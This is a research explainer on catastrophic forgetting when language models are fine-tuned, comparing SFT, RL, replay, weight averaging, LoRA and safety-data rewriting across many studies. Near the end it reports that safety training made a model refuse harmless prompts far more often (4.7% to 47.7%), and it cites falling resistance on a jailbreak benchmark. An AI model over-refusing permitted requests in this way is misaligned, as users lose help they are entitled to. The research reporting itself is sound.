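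Some of the losses after RL came from new habits. In one tool-use problem, the Qwen base model made a single correct request for facts about axolotls. After RL, it made the same request but then invented the rest of the conversation and repeated the request, so the scoring program marked it wrong. Another error was a wrong answer given in the required form. In a HaluEval question, background text dated *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s, and the base model correctly rejected the claim that *First for Women* began earlier. The RL model accepted the claim.

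The damage from SFT is harder to judge. As in Huan and colleagues' experiment, a HaluEval score near zero must reflect a failure to answer in a recognizable way. The science, tool-use and refusal tests also cut off each response at 4,096 tokens. A model that has just learned to reason at length could easily reach that limit before answering, as Ren and colleagues' model did even with a much higher one.

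HEAD-QA and MC-TACO avoid this problem because they compare the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. SFT raised Qwen's MC-TACO score by 17 points and did not lower its HEAD-QA score. Gemma lost 5 points on HEAD-QA and 9 on MC-TACO after SFT. This suggests that much of Qwen's apparent loss was a failure to produce answers, while Gemma may have lost some underlying ability. Gemma also lost 8 points on MC-TACO after RL.

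SFT beat RL on GPQA Diamond, raising the Qwen base model's score to 56.1%, compared with 47.3% after RL and 49.7% with the added coding problems. It also did much better on AIME. Developers who want a strong reasoning model quickly may therefore still prefer SFT from a good teacher and then look for ways to limit the side effects.

### Which strategies survive

Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a simplified model that first chooses a strategy, such as algebra or exhaustive search, and then carries it out. Training on old problems changes how likely the model is to choose each strategy on a new one. The effect depends on how similarly the model represents the new problem and each training problem, which they measure with a number c. They give each strategy z a total:

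$$\text{RL: } \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{1}[z \text{ works on problem } i] \qquad\quad \text{SFT: } \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the teacher used } z \text{ on problem } i]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Under the theorem, only the strategies with the highest total remain after enough training. With RL, these strategies keep the same proportions relative to each other as in the starting model.

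Suppose the starting model would use strategies A, B, C and D on a new problem with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. It trains on one similar problem that A, B and C all solve. RL removes D and raises the others to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, so the model becomes more likely to solve a new problem that needs B. If the teacher used A, SFT leaves only A, and the model can no longer solve that problem. If the teacher had used B, SFT would do better than RL because the model would always choose B. If the new problem needs D, both methods make the model forget how to solve it.

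RL is less protective when there are many training problems. If strategy A works on two equally similar problems and strategy B works on only one of them, A has the higher total and B disappears, even though RL never penalized a correct use of B. The theorem also assumes a very weak KL penalty. With no penalty, the model would keep only the working strategies that were most likely at the start.

The proof assumes that the model's internal representation of each problem is fixed and that the training problems don't interfere with one another. Neither assumption holds for a real language model, so the theorem shows how RL could preserve more than SFT but doesn't predict how much more.

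The theorem could explain Gemma's heavier losses. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, probably reasons more like another Qwen model than like Gemma, so copying it would remove fewer of the strategies that the Qwen student already tended to use. But Gemma, unlike the Qwen student, had also been instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model family from that of the starting point. A run on Gemma's base model would help separate them.

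### When a few examples beat RL

The best argument against RL from the base model is that SFT can teach more with far less training. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and had DeepSeek-R1 answer each one once. They kept all the answers, 85% of which were correct. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on this data for five passes and compared it with three published models that other groups had trained from the same base model with RL.

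| | Base model | SimpleRL-32B | DAPO-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | SFT on 920 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | – | 8,000 | 17,000 | 57,000 | 920 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 27.3 | 50.6 | 41.9 | 61.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 32.9 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| HMMT 2025, mathematics | 1.9 | 5.4 | 13.8 | 20.9 | 34.6 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 34.9 | 48.4 | 48.7 | 57.7 | 60.0 |
| MATH500 | 70.1 | 89.2 | 68.0 | 90.7 | 93.8 |

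The distilled model did best on every test. GPQA is the only test that requires much knowledge outside mathematics, and all three RL models improved on it by at least 13 points. This is some evidence that RL from the base model doesn't generally destroy scientific knowledge, although the models could have lost individual facts and still scored higher by making better use of what they retained.

DAPO-32B scored slightly below the base model on MATH500. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because its training problems all had whole-number answers, while MATH500 includes other kinds. If so, RL taught a narrow answering habit that interfered with a skill the base model already had.

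The distilled model also reasoned differently. Like its teacher, it often used words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", while DAPO-32B worked through fixed steps much as the base model had. When the researchers blocked these words, the distilled model's scores fell but stayed comparable, so it had learned more than a set of phrases. RL's tendency to keep a model close to its base could therefore limit new learning as well as damage to existing abilities.

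The comparison leaves out the extensive RL that made DeepSeek-R1, a much bigger model, a good teacher. Distillation passes on the results of that earlier RL. The comparison also measures the models' gains in reasoning without systematically testing what they forgot. Training on the same 920 examples might have worsened instruction following or weakened refusals, as training on distilled reasoning did in other experiments.

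### Solved problems that become unsolved

RL can also make a model start to fail on problems it had solved earlier in training. Once every sampled answer to a problem is correct, GRPO no longer learns from that problem, but training on other problems still changes the weights.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, looked for this within a single run on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Accuracy on a validation set leveled off after about 100 steps of GRPO, but the number of questions the model had once answered correctly and now got wrong kept rising. New failures increasingly offset new successes, so the forgetting did not show up in average accuracy.

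Qin and colleagues also rechecked training problems that the model had once solved in every attempt. In 269 of 1,275 checks, or 21%, it now gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. This figure probably overstates forgetting, because each check usually consisted of eight attempts, and a model whose chance of solving a problem stayed at 97% would still make at least one mistake in 22% of such checks. The records also come from a run of their own method, which deliberately brings old problems back, so they don't measure how much a model forgets under ordinary GRPO.

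Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Arctic-SWE*, 2026) have clearer evidence from agents that fix software bugs. They used RL to train Qwen3.5-4B, which had apparently already been post-trained, and retired each task once the model had solved it in all eight attempts. They later tested saved copies of the model on 300 retired tasks from each of three collections. The average reward was 0.95 to 0.97 at step 350 and about 0.85 at step 500, a fall of 0.10 to 0.12 in each collection. Lucky passes can't explain this fall, because the model could still do the tasks at step 350.

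The training reward barely reflected the problem because it counted every retired task as solved. Meanwhile, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a separate test of real software bugs, fell 8.6 points from its peak of 64.2% but remained higher than before training.

Qwen3.5-9B, trained with the same tasks and settings, lost only 0.003 to 0.013 on its own retired tasks. Liu and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacked the capacity to keep its old solutions while it learned the hardest remaining tasks. Their explanation is plausible but untested, and it rests on one run at each size.

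Not all RL causes losses this large. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Forgetting* that RL on five sequences of reasoning tasks lowered performance on earlier tasks by only 2.47 points on average. They used Qwen3-4B for text and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for images. In one ten-task sequence, they compared the directions in which different tasks would move the weights and found that 82% of pairs were at least partly aligned, so learning one task tended to help with another. But each sequence contained related tasks, such as several kinds of algebra, so the result may not extend to abilities that have little in common with the training.

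All three studies appear to have measured forgetting in models that were already post-trained, not in base models. They show that on-policy RL can cause forgetting, so skipping SFT doesn't guarantee retention. But they don't show how often RL from a base model causes forgetting.

### Fewer ways to solve a problem

A model can become more accurate while solving fewer distinct problems. To measure this, researchers let it try each problem many times and count the problems it solves at least once. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), reports that Yue and colleagues (2025) found RL models did better than their base models with one or a few attempts but worse with very many. This suggested that RL makes the model favor solutions it could already find, at the expense of rarer ones.

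Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern on some tests with Qwen3-14B-Base. After RL on mathematics, single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.7% to 33.5%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. This fall is weak evidence by itself because it comes from two of the 30 problems, one of which the base model had solved only three times and the other only once. On AIME 2025, the number of problems solved at least once rose by two.

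The evidence from programming problems is stronger. The Qwen model trained on mathematics and code solved 12 problems that the base model never did, but failed in every attempt on 22 that the base model could solve. One of those 22 was to sum the differences between all pairs in a long list. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, including one in which it sorted the list first. After RL, every program the model wrote was too slow. Luck can't explain a fall from 37% to zero, so RL made the model lose a skill it had shown regularly.

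RL can also make rare successes more common. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51% after RL on mathematics. Whether a model can solve more or fewer problems after RL evidently depends on the task and the training data.

Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to group 16 answers to each of 240 questions by method. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, but 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a method that hadn't appeared among the base model's 16. The base model may use these methods too, since 16 samples would miss many that it uses rarely.

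### Refusals and false statements

A base model may refuse some harmful requests because its pretraining data contain examples of refusals, but RL on mathematics does not reward refusals. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen base model's refusal accuracy on WildGuardTest fell from 74.0% to 66.3% after RL. On WildJailbreak, a set of attempts to get around safety training, a similar measure fell from 29.4% to 21.0%. SFT lowered both scores much more, to 24.5% and 3.9%, although the limit on response length may have contributed.

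The evidence on false statements is mixed. The Qwen model's drop on HaluEval suggests that RL made it worse at spotting them, but it scored below chance both before and after training. A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues describes one study in which RL or SFT alone increased hallucination while the two together reduced it, and another in which RL often increased hallucination even after SFT.

### Can later RL repair the damage from SFT?

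If RL could restore whatever SFT had damaged, developers would have little reason to skip SFT. The SimpleQA scores from DeepSeek's intermediate models suggest that RL can restore factual recall. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of recovery more systematically in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, starting from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which they describe as base models.

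In one task, the model had to combine four playing cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. The test of wider ability counted them as 11, 12 and 13, so a model that had only learned the old rule would fail. With SFT, Llama's accuracy under the changed rule peaked early and then declined, while its accuracy under the training rule kept improving. The model was losing a flexible skill it had developed earlier in the same SFT run, which isn't quite the same as losing knowledge from pretraining.

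Jin and colleagues then applied RL to checkpoints from throughout the SFT run. RL restored some of the lost accuracy, but only from checkpoints in the middle of the run, when the model solved about 40% to 80% of the training problems and so gave RL a useful mix of successes and failures. Even then, accuracy rarely exceeded its earlier peak during SFT. They also report that RL with no SFT at all could lower performance outside the training task when the model started out too weak at that task.

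They repeated the test on a more typical training sequence, with SFT on worked reasoning followed by RL on mathematics. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Test | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, following instructions | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| TruthfulQA, truthfulness | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| GPQA, science | 33.9 | 32.8 | 33.9 |
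| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level knowledge | 27.7 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| Average | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |

RL recovered most of the loss in average score but almost none of the loss in instruction following. Gains on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA made up the difference, so the average makes the recovery look more complete than it was. The MMLU-Pro gain is also uncertain because the scores are consistent with a test of 70 questions, and if so, the rise from 65.7% to 71.4% is only four more correct answers. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, RL recovered just 1.6 of the 4.4 points the model had lost on average. These figures compare RL with the best SFT checkpoint, so they don't show whether either model regained the original model's performance.

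RL is much better at repairing the task it trains on. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, deliberately put errors into worked solutions to school mathematics problems and used them for SFT on the base model OLMo-2-1B. When every solution contained an error, average accuracy after SFT was 13.8%, compared with 43.6% for correct solutions. GRPO then raised both to about 60%. (These scores allow the model two attempts per problem.)

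GRPO applied directly to the same base model reached only 35%. Starting with SFT on eight three-line examples raised this to 69.3%, even though the examples had wrong sums and could teach little more than how to lay out an answer. Eight examples with correct sums gave 60.9%, so these figures must vary a lot by chance, but both are far above 35%. For a weak base model, a tiny amount of SFT may therefore make RL work much better while overwriting little knowledge. Misra and colleagues tested only school mathematics, so whether the eight examples left the model's other abilities intact is unknown.

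## How can the loss be reduced?

Developers can limit forgetting by using low learning rates and on-policy methods such as SDFT and Iterative-SFT. They can also limit it by preserving the model's old outputs, keeping its weights close to their starting values, or changing the tokens and examples it learns from.

### Replay without the old data

Replay mixes earlier text into new training, as OpenAI did with pretraining text in PPO-ptx. Most people who fine-tune an open model don't have its pretraining data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues get around this by having the model write the replay text itself. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model, sample text from it and minimize

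$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_0}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

L_new is the ordinary SFT loss on the new task, π₀ is the starting model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is measured from the starting model to the trained one. This penalty compares the two models on text that represents what the starting model already knew, which GRPO's penalty does not do.

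A simpler version trains on the sampled text with the ordinary next-token loss. On average, both versions change the weights in the same direction. The KL version is less noisy because it uses the starting model's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the sampled token.

Marek and colleagues first trained a tiny model on four digit tasks, one after another. Ordinary training erased each earlier skill, while replay preserved all of them. They then took a base model with 205 million weights, pretrained on general web text, and trained it on mathematical text. Of the methods they tried, forgetting was lowest with the KL penalty, and text generated by the model worked as well as the real pretraining data.

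Their largest experiment started from an instruct model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model wrote text that resembled pretraining data when given only the marker that begins a document. Examples included a report of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. The new task was writing Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with about 200,000 training examples. Ordinary SFT lowered the average score on three tests of science and general knowledge, but the KL penalty almost eliminated this loss.

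The KL penalty worked equally well on pretraining text from Olmo 3. However, training on the Olmo text with the ordinary loss caused more forgetting than using no replay, possibly because the model then had to learn a second unfamiliar source of text. The KL penalty is therefore the better choice for a developer who replays another model's data.

All three tests of old skills were multiple-choice, the format in which Joshi and colleagues saw the smallest losses. The experiment doesn't show whether replay preserves instruction following or refusals. Both behaviors come from post-training, and text that looks like web documents contains few examples of them.

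*Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ding and Wang, 2025) uses replay text that looks more like conversation. The researchers gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it wrote 100,000 user requests. Llama and two other strong models each wrote three answers to every request and graded all nine, and the researchers kept the best. They trained Llama on a mixture of 83% replay and 17% medical questions.

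The model averaged 39.2% on four general tests after training, compared with 39.0% before. When Ding and Wang replaced the replay data with one of eight public instruction datasets, the average fell to between 35.9% and 38.8%. The worst dataset lowered the mathematics score from 23.3% to 15.4%. Their main results don't include medical scores or a run without replay, so they don't show how much the model learned or how much it would have forgotten without replay.

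### Replay in a 120-billion-weight model

Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, used replay when training Nemotron 3 Super further on Welsh, British culture and command-line tasks. NVIDIA had already trained this model to follow instructions and reason at length. About 22% of Drayson's training samples were replay, which combined some of the model's published post-training data with answers and reasoning written by the original model.

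The score on command-line tasks rose from 43.6% to 52.7%, and accuracy on 50 Welsh science questions rose from 54% to 72%. Accuracy on school mathematics hardly changed (93.6% to 94.0%). The final model therefore learned without an obvious loss, but Drayson did not train a version of this size without replay, so the mixture may not be the reason.

Replay appeared to help less in Drayson's trials on a 4-billion-parameter model. Without replay of the model's own answers, instruction following fell from 88.7% to 86.1% and mathematics from 85.8% to 81.7%. With replay, instruction following was 88.2%, but mathematics was still only 81.1%. The replay prompts came from a collection of chats, so replay may have protected only the skills those chats covered. Drayson also changed other settings between the runs, so the comparison is weak evidence about replay.

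### Faster training and the limit of capacity

Replay can also make training faster. Marek and colleagues pretrained small models on English and then taught them Spanish. Lower learning rates reduced forgetting, but halving an already low rate roughly doubled the number of updates needed without preserving any more English. With replay, the models could learn Spanish quickly at a high rate and avoid most of the forgetting that such a rate normally causes. These models had only 6 million weights, so it is unknown how much replay would speed up training in a large model.

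Replay can't help if a model has no capacity left for the new material. Earlier research estimated that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight, which would be 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million weights. Marek and colleagues pretrained one model of this size on 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000. With replay, the first learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could improve its Spanish only by losing some English.

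Heavily pretrained models learned Spanish but forgot a lot of English when the penalty was weak, and kept their English but failed to reach the Spanish target within 100 passes over the data when it was strong. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same initial pretraining loss.

This matters for small models used today, because developers have trained some on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight. But most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million weights, and the researchers inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss instead of measuring stored information directly.

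### Averaging the old and new weights

After training, merging undoes part of the weight change. It replaces the trained weights θ with (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, where θ₀ are the starting weights and α is between 0 and 1. This needs no old data, and a developer can try many values of α without retraining.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested weight averaging on OpenLLaMA-3B, a base model. They first trained it to follow instructions, then repeatedly had it write several answers and trained it on the answers a reward model rated highest. This second stage made it worse at reading comprehension and translation, even though it was learning from its own answers. Averaging the weights from before and after the second stage gave a better trade-off between reward and old skills than nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping early and penalizing weight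 changes.

Averaging also beat replay of real pretraining text on two of three groups of tests, even when replay used up to four times as much pretraining text as new data. Lin and colleagues suggest that replay did poorly because the replayed text covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

Choosing a separate α for the early, middle and late layers improved the method. On Zephyr-7B-β, which already had preference training, this raised the reading-comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The share of the model's replies that a judge preferred to GPT-4's also rose, from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small, and the researchers acknowledge that some alignment tax remains.

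An averaged model sometimes does better than the fine-tuned model even on the new task. Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found this in language models and attributed it to overfitting. Fine-tuning fits accidental features of its dataset, and averaging removes some of that error, though the model also learns a little less. However, Harmon and colleagues' failed merges of released models suggest that averaging isn't reliable when training has moved the weights far.

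### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the changes during training instead. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is now a scaling factor. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank r is 16, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. This saves memory and computation, and it might also seem likely to prevent forgetting, because the correction can change W in only 16 directions.

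The evidence that LoRA reduces forgetting is mixed. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports average forgetting of 0.6 points with LoRA and 19.9 with full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights. But the fully fine-tuned models had higher average accuracy at the end (64.5% compared with 59.5%), so LoRA forgot less partly because it learned less. The experiment used BERT, an older kind of model that classifies text rather than generating it. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), LoRA and full fine-tuning caused about the same amount of forgetting.

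In the mathematics experiment with 205 million weights, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. But Marek and colleagues used the same low learning rate for every method, and LoRA might have done better with a different one.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to the choice of learning rate. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues reported that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning, based on a comparison at the learning rate that taught the new task best. Liu, Wang and Zhang reproduced this result when they chose the rate the same way, then tried a range of rates on the base models GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. For any LoRA checkpoint, they could find a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Joshi and colleagues' criticism of comparisons between SFT and RL therefore also applies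 to comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

In one study, full fine-tuning did best when it used the same optimizer as pretraining. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and the study mainly used AdamW and Muon. GPT-2 models pretrained with either optimizer forgot less when fine-tuned with the same one. The researchers argue that each optimizer shapes the model's internal activity in its own way, so further updates from the same optimizer disturb it less. Matching the optimizer takes no extra work if the developer knows which one was used in pretraining.

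LoRA may still be the best choice when memory is limited. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares six methods that train only a small number of weights, and LoRA had the lowest forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three, it had the highest forgetting, after the selection procedure had chosen a high learning rate.

### Ignoring lessons that contradict a confident model

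Some tokens in an SFT example may do much more damage than others. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the damage to "confident conflicts", where the model strongly expects one token but the training data contain another. The paper detects these conflicts using entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over many.

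Their method multiplies the SFT loss on each token by

$$w_t = \frac{H_t^{\text{top-}20}}{\ln 20}$$

where H is the entropy over the model's 20 most likely next tokens. Suppose a model gives its favorite token a probability of 0.98 and the teacher's token 0.02. The entropy is about 0.10 and the weight about 0.03, so the loss falls from 3.9 to 0.13. If the model instead gives 20 tokens a probability of 0.05 each, the weight is 1 and the teacher's token keeps its full loss of 3.0. TALR looks only at the probability of the teacher's token, so it would reduce both losses.

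Diao and colleagues tested this on 19,000 mathematics problems with correct answers from a large Qwen model. All three starting models appear to be instruct models. Each cell in the table gives the average mathematics score, then the average score on three tests of general ability.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-32B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 / 81.1 | 43.8 / 84.8 | 34.5 / 76.6 |
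| SFT | 69.4 / 76.5 | 66.5 / 81.6 | 40.1 / 70.6 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 69.0 / 79.6 | 53.6 / 80.9 | 36.7 / 70.5 |
| TALR | 64.4 / 76.2 | 59.5 / 79.9 | 40.0 / 71.5 |
| Entropy-adaptive | 69.3 / 80.1 | 65.5 / 83.7 | 39.4 / 72.7 |

The best evidence comes from the 32-billion-weight model, where entropy-adaptive training kept nearly all of the large gain in mathematics and cut the general loss from 3.2 points to 1.1. The 4-billion-weight model had little to gain from these data, and most of its loss under SFT came from a single test of Chinese pronouns, where its score fell from 85.2% to 74.5%. On medical data and tool use, entropy-adaptive training again reduced forgetting, but neither it nor SFT raised the new-task score by more than about a point.

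Diao and colleagues tried removing the conflicting tokens altogether. When they dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, Qwen3-4B's mathematics score ended at 65.6%, below where it started. Some of the conflicting tokens are evidently useful for training.

The method adds almost no computation and needs no old data. Its main weakness is that it preserves a model's confident mistakes along with its knowledge, so it is a poor way to correct outdated facts. It may also work poorly for safety training. If a model confidently starts to help with a dangerous request, the first words of a refusal conflict with its predictions, and the method suppresses that kind of conflict.

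### Rewriting safety examples in the model's own words

A developer can also reduce conflicts by changing the examples before training. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the model each safety example and ask it to restate the reasoning and answer in its own words. If a rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the instructions, they use the original text instead. They then run ordinary SFT on the resulting examples.

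They started from two sizes of s1.1, the reasoning model in Huang and colleagues' main safety experiment. They used DirectRefusal again, along with STAR-1 and R1-ACT, which contain longer safety reasoning. In the table, reasoning is the average accuracy on four tests, and safety is the average share of safe responses on three.

| Model | Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original data | Safety, rewritten |
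|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B (57.8 reasoning, 38.3 safety before) | DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| s1.1-7B | STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| s1.1-7B | R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| s1.1-32B (68.4 reasoning, 27.6 safety before) | DirectRefusal | 47.0 | 60.1 | 97.0 | 93.9 |

Rewriting removed most of the safety tax from DirectRefusal in the smaller model, though the reasoning score still ended 9 points below where it started. Rewriting helped much less with STAR-1.

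Xie and colleagues conclude that the tax arises because the safety data differs from the model's own way of writing. However, some of the benefit of rewriting might come from variety, because it replaces DirectRefusal's one repeated sentence of reasoning with many different ones. Having another model rewrite the data would separate the two explanations.

Using fewer examples may also help. Training s1.1 on ten examples from DirectRefusal raised its safety average from 38.3% to 89.3%, which suggests that it still had most of its ability to refuse. But models trained on ten examples answered only 30% to 52% of harmless prompts, depending on the dataset, down from 100%.

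LoRA may work especially well for safety training of reasoning models. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on DirectRefusal. Even at rank 1, LoRA made them about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to its original level. They argue this is because refusing requires changing very few directions, while reasoning depends on many and can tolerate a small disturbance. LoRA lost this advantage when they started from an ordinary instruct model and tried to preserve instruction following.

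Xie and colleagues had less success with LoRA on the original DirectRefusal data. Their model's scores on all three safety tests did not change, so the training may have taught it nothing. LoRA on the rewritten data gave their best result, with 98.7% on safety and 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above the starting model's score.

### Rewarding safe reasoning

Safety training can also use RL. Sun and colleagues begin with SFT on 100 safety prompts and then apply GRPO with four rewards. The model is rewarded for recognizing a harmful request in its reasoning, keeping its reasoning and answer free of harmful content, making the answer agree with the reasoning, and giving useful advice alongside the refusal. GPT-4o checks the responses against written guidelines for each prompt. The researchers call these rewards verifiable, although no program proves the answers right.

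Their correction for conflicts between the two goals removes the part of the safety gradient, g_s, that opposes the reasoning gradient, g_r:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

For example, if g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−1, 2), their inner product is −1 and the corrected safety gradient is (0, 2). The correction removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes g_r and keeps the rest.

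The table shows the starting models' average scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. The starting models are reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model size | Before safety training | SFT on STAR-1 | GRPO, one safety reward | Sun and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 43.5 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 68.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

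RL alone did not avoid the safety tax. GRPO with a single safety reward caused almost as much loss as SFT in the 7-billion-weight model, although it did much less harm to the largest model. The full method nearly removed the average loss and raised the 7-billion-weight model's average safety score from 44.0% to 92.8%.

The average doesn't show that coding fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The gradient correction seems to contribute little. Without it, the coding score was 32.5%, a difference of about two problems, and the MATH-500 score was 90.6% instead of 93.1%. Leaving out the reasoning problems lowered coding further, to 30.1%. These problems act as a kind of replay, so part of the method's success comes from continuing to practice the skills it aims to preserve.

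Safety training also made the 7-billion-weight model in the table refuse more harmless prompts. Its safety scores match those of a version that refused 47.7% of them, up from 4.7% before training. Adding harmless prompts to the training reduced the refusal rate to 22.3% but lowered safety by about 3 points.

### What each remedy requires

The table compares the usual requirements of each method.

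| Method | Old data | Reward | Extra sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with a KL penalty | No, the model can write it | No | Once, before training |
| Averaging weights | No | No | No |
| LoRA | No | No | No |
| Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning | No | No | No |
| Rewriting examples | No | No | Once, before training |
| RL with graded safety rewards | Problems that exercise old skills | Yes | Throughout training |

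Averaging, LoRA and entropy-adaptive training take the least compute to try, but they don't specify which old abilities to preserve. Replay does, as long as its text covers those abilities. Rewriting suits a developer who already has good examples in a style unfamiliar to the model, and it takes far less compute than RL. Sun and colleagues used eight high-end GPUs for their smaller models and 1,024 AI chips for the one with 671 billion weights, and they used GPT-4o to grade the answers.

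Developers can also combine these methods. Drayson used LoRA and replay together, and Xie and colleagues got their best result from LoRA on rewritten examples. None of these studies compares all the methods on the same model with equally careful tuning, so a developer choosing a method would still need to test the model's old skills directly.
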